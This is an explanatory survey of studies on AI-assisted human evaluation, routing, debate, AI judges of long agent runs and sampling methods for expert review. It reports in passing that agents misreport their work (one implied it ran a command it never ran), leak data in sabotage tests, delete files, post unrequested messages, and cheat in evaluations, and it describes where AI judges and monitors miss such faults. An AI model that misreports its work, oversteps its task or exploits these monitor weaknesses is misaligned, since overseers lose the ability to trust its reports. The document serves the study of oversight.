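The 67.3% and 73.3% in the table come from separate groups tested at the same time, so evidence did help the less experienced evaluators. But every form of assistance made ratings slower, and a team that measured the benefit once and kept the display would have continued to slow its evaluators down after they no longer needed the help.

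The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the results, which tends to make a router look better than it is. Several nearby thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the gain probably doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62, but that threshold might do worse on new sentences.

### The same ideas on eight kinds of question

Shi and colleagues tested routing and assistance on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, with 416 evaluators. The questions included tests of cultural knowledge, facts to look up, logic puzzles, and judgments about which of two chatbot replies a user preferred or whether a chatbot's message was deceptive. The team left out tasks on which a model scored 70% or more in screening, so that people would have errors to correct.

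Two of the datasets concern agents. The 640 SafeAgentBench questions are about whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. The 106 SHADE-Arena questions are about whether an agent behaved suspiciously while doing its work. Only the SHADE-Arena questions resemble reviewing a trajectory, and they make up less than 3% of the questions across all datasets.

#### How assistance changed the answers

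Evaluators worked alone or with one of two kinds of AI help. In the first, Claude Sonnet gave its three most likely answers in random order, each with a short explanation. In the second, Gemini split the question into subtasks, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the evaluator.

| Assistance | Overall accuracy | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Opportunity |
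|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 12.7% |
| Three answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 7.1% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% | 13.2% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 8.0% |

(The column for questions the model got right and the opportunities with assistance follow from the published figures.)

With Gemini's subtasks, people became two points more accurate overall but much worse at correcting Gemini. They improved on questions that Gemini already answered correctly, where a router could have used Gemini's answer. The accuracy a perfect router could reach with Gemini therefore fell from 76.6% to about 71.4%. Evaluators' overall accuracy alone would have made this assistance look like a success.

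Evaluators still followed the model when they were shown alternative answers. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, evaluators who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. In one of these questions, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend". The chatbot chose "statistically less likely", which assumed the user was male, and then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted evaluators called this deceptive. Two of the three who saw Sonnet's list did not, although the list included the right answer.

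The subtasks left people little to do on some questions. For cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers itself. The subtasks could also mislead people when Gemini was right. On a question about a Danish film director's year of birth, the three evaluators saw only Gemini's subtasks, not its correct final answer. Each started from a different pre-filled fact and ended up with a different wrong director.

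Results varied a lot between datasets. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. But Sonnet's list lowered accuracy by 26 points on questions that required looking up facts, probably in part because the assistant couldn't search the web.

#### Were the evaluators comparable?

The researchers collected data for the three conditions in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. The groups could therefore have differed in ability or effort. Some groups were also small. Eleven people answered all the unassisted questions about household robots, while 43 answered the version with subtasks.

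Weaker evaluators in the assisted groups would not explain the main result well, though. Weaker evaluators should have done worse on all kinds of questions, but the assisted groups did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. We would expect this pattern if people were following the model, and Jain and colleagues also found it with separate groups tested at the same time. The exact size of the drop is less certain.

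#### Why the routers gained so little

The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration and human–AI pairing, with up to three routing policies for each. One policy chose whichever of the human or AI was more confident, another used the human when the AI's confidence was below a threshold, and a third used both confidence scores to predict which was right. Even when the researchers picked the best policy for each combination after seeing the test results, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human or AI alone.

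That average gives a small dataset as much weight as a large one. With all test questions pooled, using the answer of whichever was more confident, Sonnet or unassisted people, beat Sonnet alone by about 0.9 points. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have beaten Sonnet by about 12 points.

The routers did poorly because confidence only weakly predicted correctness. If we pick one question that Sonnet answered correctly and one that it got wrong, Sonnet reports higher confidence in the correct answer about 73% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for groups of evaluators, whose confidence is measured by how much they agreed.

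Confident errors are the hardest for a router to catch. On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 questions that people got right, and the router kept Sonnet's answer on all 39. One policy trained to predict which source was right chose Gemini on every test question, so it missed all 418 Gemini errors that people could have corrected.

Routing and assistance can also work against each other. Assistance improves people's accuracy on questions the AI gets right, but this adds little when a router already uses the AI's answer on most of those questions. People's extra mistakes on other questions can remain. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the combined system was 7.2 points less accurate with people who had seen Sonnet's list than with people who had worked alone.

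### Why the two studies reached different results

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. In the fact-checking study, only showing people evidence without a verdict clearly raised accuracy, and Shi and colleagues didn't test that. Both of their methods showed people the model's answers to the question or its parts, which is closer to the displays that caused over-reliance in the earlier study. Their assistants also had no web search, so they could provide less outside evidence.

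The routing results differ for another reason. The AI fact-checker did one kind of task, and people were better than it was on the sentences where its confidence was low. In the later study, which covered eight kinds of question, low confidence often meant only that the question was hard for everyone. When Sonnet's answers varied and people disagreed with it, people were right more often on cultural questions (33 to 17), but Sonnet was right more often on logic and language puzzles (17 to 11). A single confidence threshold can't suit both kinds of question. The later study also set its thresholds on some questions and tested them on others, which is harder.

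In a study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of 952 test questions correctly and people answered 49.9% correctly. The best router, which chose between the model's answer and the person's, reached 69.3%. The opportunity for routing to improve on the model was only 8.9%, and on questions about deception, the model's confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance. Showing people the model's two most likely answers on low-confidence questions raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, with a clear benefit only when the model was right.

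The three studies are not fully independent, because Rishub Jain worked on all of them and they share much of their method. They still suggest that routing should start with a single well-understood task, and that developers should measure whether low confidence identifies cases that people judge better.

### AI critiques and debate

An AI can also help by looking for faults. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model that criticised code, outperformed individual people, but according to Jain and colleagues, people working with it did no better than the model alone. A critic that reports more problems may also invent more, giving the evaluator more claims to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a study of debate as a training method, cites earlier evidence that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise. A better critic may therefore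 only keep pace with the work it reviews.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so the judge could follow the dispute even without being able to answer the question alone.

Early human experiments gave mixed results. Short debates didn't help judges answer questions about a long text when they couldn't see all of it. Debate did help in a later experiment, where the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In the fact-checking study, people who saw one AI argument for each verdict were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than those who worked alone. They showed no over-reliance on the AI, but they also didn't benefit when it was right. They had about twice as much text to read as with any other kind of help,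 and some may have ignored it.

The newest results with human judges are more encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied 507 people who judged claims about little-known science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for an assigned answer and people could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

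The rise is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is still low for a choice between two statements. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people answered correctly, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate group also started below 50%, so even random changes of mind would have raised its score, while the comparison group started slightly above 50%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that debate can weaken false beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges.

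When Carro and colleagues reanalysed people's post-debate answers as group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

The single adviser was also a weak comparison, because the researchers assigned it the wrong answer in half the sessions. A real assistant would normally give its own best answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested simpler forms of help in two human studies, including letting people consult a model freely, and found no overall advantage. According to the paper, no published test was known in which an oversight method had beaten free consultation with a modern frontier model. Debate has looked better on a familiar subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy with debate.

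### From sentences to hundred-step trajectories

The formula for a perfect router applies to any material, but the measured gains may not carry over to other material. The closest evidence comes from the 106 SHADE-Arena questions, 105 of which the researchers could compare with Qwen, a smaller model. On those 105, Qwen was right 63.8% of the time and people 61.0%. A perfect router would have reached 83.8%, because on 20% of the questions people were right and Qwen was wrong. The best routers reached 66.7%, which is three more correct answers than Qwen alone.

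These figures are uncertain even apart from the small sample. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people got 42.2% of 64 SHADE-Arena questions right, which is worse than guessing between yes and no. The labels may also be wrong. In one run, the label implied that evaluators had trusted a model's mistaken suspicion, but Shi and colleagues found that the agent had leaked data as the model described. The label seemed to record whether the sabotage had succeeded, not whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious.

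Over-reliance probably carries over to long runs, and could be worse there. An evaluator who doubts an AI's verdict on a sentence can search for the answer in a couple of minutes, but checking a verdict on a 180-step run may take an hour of reading, so accepting it is more tempting. In the interface study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who missed an agent's error were more confident with the new display than with the old one.

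People may also notice an AI's mistake without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a wrong AI rating and 17% after seeing a correct one, so catching the errors had little effect on their own ratings.

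Researchers already use the riskier kind of assistance on agent runs because labeling without it is so slow. *Failure as a Process* covers 1,794 coding runs with more than 63,000 steps, and its annotators started from a model's draft labels. The researchers could have tested whether the drafts influenced the annotators by asking some of them to label the same runs without drafts.

Showing evidence without a verdict is harder for a trajectory than for a sentence, and the choice of evidence can itself mislead the evaluator. A few quotations may be enough to check a sentence, but for the factory task an assistant would have to choose a handful of steps and file extracts from a huge record. An evaluator who saw the loan clause next to the proposed borrowing could spot the problem immediately. But if the assistant didn't recognise that the clause mattered, it would leave the clause out, and the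 evaluator might conclude from the remaining evidence that nothing was wrong.

One way to keep people's judgement independent is to ask for it before showing them the AI's. Shi and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. The DeepFact experts judged every claim themselves before seeing an agent's objections, and in response they corrected many more mistakes than they introduced. However, judging a long run independently first takes most of the time that assistance is meant to save.

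Confidence scores are also harder to use for long runs. A run can contain a correct spreadsheet, a misread contract and a deleted file, and a router can't identify from one score which of them needs a person. Routing each part separately would help, but evaluators could lose sight of the original question, as they can when an evaluation is divided into subtasks. Having an AI judge read a long run 50 times also costs more than having it check a sentence 50 times.

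Debate could be better suited to long runs than to single sentences. It helped people when the debaters had read something the judge had not, and an evaluator without time to read 180 steps is in a similar position. One AI could argue that the factory memo is sound and another that it ignores the loan contract. Each would cite particular pages and steps, and the evaluator would read only those. But if both AIs missed the clause, the evaluator would not find out about it.

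## How well do AI judges stand in for people?

Developers can use an AI judge on many more runs than people could check. In 2026 tests on computer tasks, the best judges matched carefully reviewed human labels on about 90% of runs. On runs chosen because they were hard to judge, the best scores were between 70% and 81%. Most judges erred mainly by passing work that had failed.

### How an AI judge reads a long run

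The simplest design, which Wang and colleagues used in OSWorld-Pro, gives the judge the whole record in one request. Longer runs may have to be compressed. *AgentHorizon*, whose longest run has 358 steps, shrank every screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels for this kind of judge, and for some models combined four screenshots into one image. This could easily make small figures in a spreadsheet unreadable.

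Another option is to show the judge only part of the record. In *OSReward*, judges read all the agent's written reasoning and actions but saw only the last five screenshots. In the factory task, such a judge would probably see the finished memo but not the page of the loan contract that the agent opened much earlier.

The judge can also be an agent that opens files, searches the log and chooses which screenshots to view. In *AgentHorizon*, where the median run has 121 steps, GPT-5.5 as the judge used an average of 19 tool calls and 12 screenshots per run, at a cost of about $0.40. It could examine those screenshots closely but first had to work out which ones mattered.

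Zhuge and colleagues tested this last design in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024). Their judge inspected the files coding agents produced. It agreed with human experts about 90% of the time and cut evaluation time from 86 hours to about 2. Later studies tested judges on more kinds of work and examined their mistakes more closely.

### Three later tests

| Study | What AI judged | Source of the correct answers | Main result | Agreement between people |
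|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pisupati and colleagues (*Counsel*) | Single steps in 225 customer-service and data-science runs | Data scientists ruled on 1,131 AI criticisms | People fully accepted 49% of the criticisms and called 25% false alarms | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, measured on 15 runs |
| *OSReward* | 1,019 web, phone and desktop runs | Three annotators per run, with senior review of split cases | The best of 27 judges was right on 89.7% of all runs and 69.7% of 284 hard ones | Pairs of annotators agreed 83.3% of the time |
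| *AgentHorizon* | 1,373 pairings of an instruction with a recorded desktop session | Known from how the pairs were made, then reviewed by people | The best judge had a balanced accuracy of 80.9% on the 528 harder pairings | Not measured |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on good runs and its accuracy on bad runs, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

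The *OSReward* labels took about 800 hours of human work, or 47 minutes per run. GPT-5.5 judged the same runs for about $45 and was right on 89.5% of them. The researchers estimate that even a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $2,300 with GPT-5.5. At 47 minutes each, people would need about 40,000 hours.

Whether 90% is good enough depends partly on how well one person would do. The three *OSReward* annotators agreed unanimously on 846 runs and split two to one on 282. Senior reviewers discarded 109 of the split cases and settled the other 173. The average annotator matched between 89% of the final labels, if the reviewers always sided with the dissenter, and 94%, if they always sided with the majority. A few later corrections could shift both figures slightly. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, is near the bottom of that range. This comparison favours the annotators,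 because their votes helped to set the labels.

About 70% of the hard runs had failed, so a judge that rejected every run would have roughly matched the 69.7% score. But most of the hard runs were ones on which the annotators had disagreed, so this result doesn't show that a single person would have done better. The strongest models tested date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may have improved.

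### Accepting the agent's own account

The 27 judges in *OSReward* wrongly passed three times as many runs as they wrongly failed. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task. In one case, the agent's account suggested it had run a required command, but the command never appeared in the terminal.

The researchers think judges make this mistake because they rely on the agent's text more than on the screenshots. When they removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge saw altered only 5–7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness did.

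That experiment also removed the list of actions, which is real evidence, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's claims. Removing only the reasoning still lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. The agent's account therefore seems to help judges on average, even though it misleads them about some failed runs. Hiding it from every judge would probably make the verdicts slightly worse.

Other simple remedies did little. More thinking time raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 2.8 points and the strongest's by 0.4. A majority vote of the top three judges gained only about one point over the best judge, because those three tended to misjudge the same runs. At least one judge was right on 99% of runs, which is unsurprising with 27 judges ranging from very lenient to quite strict.

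Training made a larger difference. A small open model caught 14% of the failures in the hard set before training and 58% afterwards. But it also accepted fewer of the good runs in that set, 66% compared with 98% before training.

A strict judge can also fail good work. In *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5 with tools passed only 10% of the bad pairings in the harder set but failed 28% of the good ones. Im's judges showed the same trade-off on forbidden database changes. Developers therefore need to know both error rates.

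### Missing evidence in a long record

*AgentHorizon* tests whether judges notice a small but important mismatch between an instruction and the work done. Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The researchers then swapped the recordings within each pair, so each instruction was matched with competent work on the other. For example, an instruction to make a logo with a triangle was matched with a 115-step recording in which the annotator drew a pentagon, but recoloured it and exported the file exactly as the instruction required.

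Without seeing the instruction, the model Qwen 3.6 27B judged 98.9% of the recordings successful, whether or not they had been swapped. The swapped recordings look as complete as the correct ones, so a judge that checks only whether the work looks finished would pass almost all of them. This result doesn't measure the judge's normal error rate, because nobody could identify the mismatches without knowing the instruction.

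The evidence was often in the middle of the recording. Balanced accuracy was 49.1%, no better than chance, with the instruction and the final screenshot but no list of actions. It was 57.7% with the instruction and the actions but no screenshots. In *OSReward*, however, judges did about as well with one final screenshot as with sixteen. One likely reason is that they could also read the agent's description of each step, whereas the people recorded for *AgentHorizon* left no descriptions.

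Letting the judge search for evidence helped some models and hurt others. The table shows balanced accuracy on the harder set.

| Model | Whole record in one request | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |

The software around the model also affects its score. Qwen scored between 51.2% and 71.6% across three different agent programs, so a developer who validates a judge in one program should test it again before moving it to another.

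Unwanted side effects were especially hard for AI judges to recognise. Claude Opus 4.7 passed a recording in which the agent posted a project update to a channel for the whole staff, although the instruction hadn't asked for that. GPT-5.5 identified only 24% of such cases as side effects, though it may have rejected others for a different reason. In *OSReward*, judges also rated whether successful runs had stayed within the user's request. The best judge scored 58.7% on a measure where giving every run the same rating scores 50%.

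### Criticising individual steps

A developer who wants to fix an agent needs to know which step went wrong and why. In *Counsel*, AI judges reviewed each step of a run, and data scientists with over ten years' experience assessed every criticism. The judges were two open models, one of them run at two levels of reasoning effort. The percentages below were calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Criticisms | Right step and sound reasoning | Right step but poor reasoning | False alarm |
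|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |

Pisupati and colleagues report slightly higher headline figures for their strongest judge, which found the right step in about 88% of cases and did so with sound reasoning in about 65%. Under either set of figures, a developer who trusted the judge's explanations would often check the right step but look for the wrong fault.

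Qwen3 had the fewest false alarms but also found fewer errors. People confirmed errors in 216 of the steps it flagged, compared with 362 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, so Qwen3 missed at least 146 errors. People assessed only flagged steps, so the number of errors that no judge flagged is unknown.

Some of the disagreement may also arise because the judges saw the run only up to the step in question, while the annotators could read the rest. A step that looks like a mistake at the time may turn out to be sensible preparation for the next one.

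### Do judges favour related models?

Researchers have repeatedly found that AI models favour their own writing, but there is little evidence from agent runs. *Counsel* compared how often judges criticised agents from their own model family and from the other family, and found no significant favouritism. This is a weak test because one agent may have made more mistakes than the other.

The human rulings allow a slightly better comparison. On customer-service runs, 24% of the high-effort GPT-OSS judge's criticisms of the Qwen agent were false alarms, compared with 11% of its criticisms of the GPT-OSS agent. This could be favouritism, or the Qwen agent may have made fewer mistakes, which would make false alarms a larger share of the criticisms it received. The judges did find fewer faults in the Qwen agent. The Qwen3 judge's false-alarm rates were almost the same for both agents.

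In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents, a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly more closely than an OpenAI judge did on runs by GPT-5.4 Mini, but the comparison covered only 32 runs. GDPval's automated grader also did worse on OpenAI's own stronger models. Using a judge from a different company from the agent's is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't make the judge's errors independent. In *OSReward*, judges from different model families agreed with each other almost as much as judges from the same family did (average kappas of 0.71 and 0.73).

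### Written answers are easier to compare

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), tested AI graders mostly on written answers, which a grader can read in full. It compared AI scores with expert scores on 235 school essays, 48 biology answers and 596 replies to harmful requests. It also included 70 logs of agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software.

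GPT-4.1, an older model, did well when given a plain rubric in a single request. Its average error was about 13% of the scale on essays, 12% on biology answers and 10% on replies to harmful requests. The average error was 16% for three administrative assistants who graded essays and 19% for three research assistants who graded biology answers. After adjustment for differences between individual graders, only GPT-4.1's advantage on essays was statistically significant. Dev and colleagues estimate that the AI grader cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders. These human graders were not experts, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4.1 could replace the experts.

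More elaborate methods often did worse. Splitting a rubric into smaller criteria raised GPT-4.1's average error from 10% to 24% on harmful requests but made almost no difference on essays.

GPT-4.1's error was smallest on the agent logs, at about 4%, even though a log could run to tens of thousands of tokens. Length alone doesn't make a record hard to judge, at least when it is all text and the rubric measures how far the agent got with a well-defined task. But the logs covered only six tasks, and one expert graded each log, so agreement between experts couldn't be measured.

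### Who is wrong when a person and a judge disagree?

Researchers test AI judges against human labels, but people also make mistakes when they label long runs. A disagreement could therefore come from an error by either the judge or the person, and agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

Suppose human labels are right on 90 of 100 runs. A perfect judge would agree with the labels on 90 runs. A judge that was wrong on the same ten runs as the people would agree on all 100, so it would look better than the perfect judge. A judge that was also right 90% of the time but made its mistakes independently would agree on 82 runs on average.

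An AI judge's high agreement with a single person is hard to interpret. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, an AI judge agreed with the human label on 97 of 100 runs. Two annotators had each labelled half of the runs, with no overlap, so it's unknown how often they would have agreed with each other. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four graduate students labelled each of 931 phone-agent runs, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time. The two papers used different tasks, but this level of disagreement shows that a single person's labels on phone runs can't be assumed to be correct.

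AI judges tend to agree less with people on questions where people also disagree with each other. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) studies agents that try to explain how parts of a neural network work. Agreement between AI judges and people, measured by kappa, was 0.75 and 0.86 on two measures of the final explanation, but 0.48 on whether the agent's plan for testing it was sound. People also agreed less with each other about the plan, so the low figure may reflect an unclear question as much as a poor judge.

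Dong and colleagues had two AI models and two groups of people judge the same 104 recorded failures. The published figures imply that the models agreed with each other on 89% of them. The human groups agreed with each other on 86%, but each group agreed with each model on only 76–82%. People and models seem to judge these runs somewhat differently, though the percentages don't show whose judgments are correct. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary runs, since this set included all the models' disagreements.

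Automatic checks are sometimes wrong. *OSReward* also compared eight judges with the final-state checks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. In 88% of the disagreements, the judge passed a run that the check had failed, and agreement fell from 76% to 57% on runs longer than 16 steps. This may be more evidence that judges are too lenient, but the judge was probably right in some of these disagreements, because Dong and colleagues found that the agent had succeeded in 8 of 57 recorded OSWorld failures.

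#### Better reference labels

A comparison between people and an AI judge is fairer when both see the same evidence. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools and images, three experts labelled 100 runs from exactly the information the judge received, so their disagreements with the judge can't come from having seen more. But if that information doesn't show that a file was deleted, both the experts and the judge will miss the deletion.

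A second review finds some mistakes, but researchers usually review only the cases where labellers disagreed. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), two groups independently labelled whether agents' work met each rubric criterion, which took about 500 hours. The researchers then rechecked only the cases where the groups disagreed, so a mistake that both groups made would have stayed in the data. *OSReward* also accepted unanimous verdicts as final at first. When senior reviewers later re-examined 373 runs for its hard set, they found 18 wrong labels that earlier checks had missed.

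Showing people the judge's reasons might help them notice an error. Rosset and colleagues recorded how often annotators changed their labels after seeing an AI verifier's output. Annotators may change a label because they found a real mistake or because they deferred to the AI, so someone still has to check the evidence.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by creating cases with known answers, as Huang and colleagues did with planted errors and *AgentHorizon* did with swapped instructions. Human review still took about three hours per recording in *AgentHorizon*, which dropped 327 of its 850 intended successes because reviewers' concerns remained unresolved. Its failures are all near misses, with none of the crashes, endless loops or gradual drift that real agents produce, so a judge that does well on near misses may still miss those failures.

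A team that uses an AI judge on its own agents' work still needs people to label some of that work. Statistical methods can use a small sample of human labels to correct the judge's average score, but they treat those labels as correct. If the people who labelled the sample had also overlooked the loan contract, the corrected score would still count the factory memo as a success.

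## How should limited expert time be spent?

A team that uses an AI judge still needs experts, but it may have only a week or two of their time for thousands of runs. The team can use that time in four main ways, each suited to a different question.

| Use of expert time | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing criteria and tests beforehand | What counts as good work, and what should the tests try? | Faults that nobody thought of |
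| Grading a random sample of runs | How often does the agent fail? | Rare faults |
| Examining selected runs | What goes wrong, and why? | Faults in runs that look normal |
| Settling disagreements between graders | Which verdict is right when they differ? | Mistakes that all the graders made |

The best way to split expert time between random and selected runs depends on the decision the team faces. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle refunds unsupervised needs to know how often the agent fails, so it should spend most of the hours on a random sample of runs. Developers who already know that the agent fails too often will learn more from selected runs.

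### Random samples and selected runs

If experts grade 200 runs chosen at random, the share they mark as failed is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate across all the runs. But random sampling often misses rare faults. In APEX-Agents, agents deleted files in about one in 850 runs, so a random sample of 200 would have a 21% chance of containing even one deletion. A program that searches every log for deletions would probably find more of them, and experts could then read just those runs.

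*Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) measured how much this kind of selection helps, using past airline and retail runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. The researchers' software looks for simple signs of trouble or success without using an AI model. These signs include a customer rephrasing a request, an agent repeating the same tool call or a thank-you at the end. Three annotators read 300 runs without knowing how the researchers had chosen each one, and judged whether a developer could learn from each run how to improve the agent.

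| How the researchers chose 100 runs | Useful to a developer | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54% | 37% |
| At least ten customer messages | 74% | 70% |
| Software signals | 82% | 52% |

With the signals, annotators read 1.22 runs for every useful one, compared with 1.85 in the random sample. The difference between using the signals and picking long conversations could be due to chance, but the long conversations were mostly failures, while the signals also found more useful runs among the successes. Two-thirds of the successful runs selected with the signals were useful, compared with 41% of those in the random sample. The standard for "useful" was rather loose. One annotator applied the label to 57% of the runs and another to 74%.

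The last column of the table shows how selecting conversations biases the estimated failure rate. Someone who estimated it from the long conversations would get 70%, nearly twice the rate in the random sample.

A team can correct for this if it also samples the runs that it didn't select. Suppose software flags 100 of 1,000 runs. Experts grade a random 50 of the flagged runs and fail 40 of them (80%), then grade a random 50 of the other 900 and fail 5 (10%). Pooling all 100 grades gives a failure rate of 45%, which is far too high. Weighting each group by its share of all the runs gives

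0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 10% = 17%

If the experts had graded only flagged runs, they could only have placed the overall failure rate somewhere between 8%, if every unflagged run had succeeded, and 98%, if every unflagged run had failed.

Some annotation software makes this mistake easy. Potato's *Signal-Based Triage Queue* shows reviewers the most suspect runs first. Reviewers who run out of time halfway through the queue will have graded only the most suspect half, so their estimate of the failure rate will be too high. The software can also display a banner explaining why a run has priority, which might influence the reviewer's verdict.

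Selecting runs is still the best way to look for particular problems. CAISI, a US government centre, reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it has used AI tools to find cheating in its own evaluations. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest looking in places such as runs that only just passed or failed, tasks on which repeated attempts gave very different scores, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. They also advise teams to review some runs that the software did not flag, because otherwise they can't tell how much it misses.

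### Correcting an AI judge with a random sample

An AI judge can grade every run, but its average may be wrong. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a random sample of expert grades to measure the judge's average error and remove it:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all runs + (experts' pass rate on the sample − judge's pass rate on the sample)

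Suppose the judge passes 70% of 5,000 runs. Experts grade a random 200 of these and pass 60%, while the judge passes 72% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is therefore 12 points too high on the sample, and the estimated expert pass rate for all 5,000 runs is 70 + (60 − 72) = 58%.

The estimate is lower than the experts' 60% because the judge passed a slightly larger share of the sample than of the whole set. That suggests the sample happened to contain slightly easier runs.

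How precise the estimate is depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree about individual runs. Suppose only the judge passes 15% of the sample, only the experts pass 3%, and they give the same verdict on the other 82%. Score a run −1 if only the judge passes it, +1 if only the experts do and 0 if they agree. The average score is −0.12, and its variance is 0.15 + 0.03 − 0.12² = 0.1656. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is then

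√(0.1656 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 5,000) ≈ 0.030, or about 3.0 percentage points

The 200 expert grades alone would give a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200), or about 3.5 points. Experts would have to grade about 275 runs to match the combined method, so using the judge saves them from grading about 75 more runs, or 25 hours of work at 20 minutes a run. The 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate still runs from about 52% to 64%.

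Having the judge grade more runs would hardly help. With 50,000 runs instead of 5,000, the standard error would still be about 2.9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 expert grades.

A poor judge can even make the estimate worse. Suppose 25% of the sample passed with the judge but not the experts, and 13% passed with the experts but not the judge. The correction would still be 12 points, but the standard error would rise to 4.3 points, so the team would do better to ignore the judge. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that PPI++, a later version of the method, deals with this by adjusting how much the judge's verdicts contribute. In the original example, the best weight is about two-thirds. Multiplying both of the judge's pass rates by that weight gives an estimate of 58.7% with a standard error of about 2.7 points.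 Using the judge this way improves precision as much as about 120 extra expert grades would.

These calculations require a random sample. If experts graded only suspicious runs, they would measure the judge's error on those runs, which may be quite different from its error on the rest. Most versions of the method have this requirement, though *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* cites newer ones that let earlier results influence which items people label next. The newer versions have to account for how items were selected, much as the weighting did in the example with flagged runs.

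The method corrects an average but doesn't identify which runs the judge got wrong. In the example, experts would fail about one in five of the runs that the judge passed (15 out of 72), but outside the sample, nobody would know which ones. That matters if developers use the judge's verdicts for training. The correction may also differ between agents, since a judge may wrongly pass more runs from an agent that describes its work confidently. A team comparing two agents should therefore have experts grade a random sample of runs from each.

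### Choosing passages within a run

Experts can also save time by reading only part of a run. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* average 65,100 tokens, roughly 50,000 words, and about three-quarters of that text is search results and web page content. Claude Opus 4.6, which was also given the correct answers, proposed the passages that annotators checked first. The annotators could move or reject its proposals before writing the final labels.

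The paper doesn't report how often annotators found the decisive error outside the proposed passages. That number would still leave out errors that the model didn't flag and the annotator didn't notice. To measure those, other annotators would have to read some runs in full without seeing the proposals, which would take over three hours per run at an ordinary reading speed.

The results also depend on which runs the annotators discarded. They removed about a quarter of the 1,674 runs that an AI model had marked as wrong, because the answer was acceptable after all, the record was incomplete, or several errors were equally to blame. Of the 1,243 that remained, only 23% failed because the agent never looked for the key evidence. That percentage doesn't apply to all failures, because the annotators had also discarded runs in which the search tool kept returning nothing.

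The paper's tool for finding these errors automatically is also called SearchAuditor. It has a model examine the run three times, first as a whole, then backwards from the question's requirements, and then forwards in time. The model then compares the three reports with the original messages and chooses a step, even if only one report supports it. With GPT-5.5, the tool found the exact step in 44.9% of runs and came within the range that annotators considered acceptable in 58.7%. An expert who read only the part it pointed to would therefore look in the wrong place in about two runs out of five.

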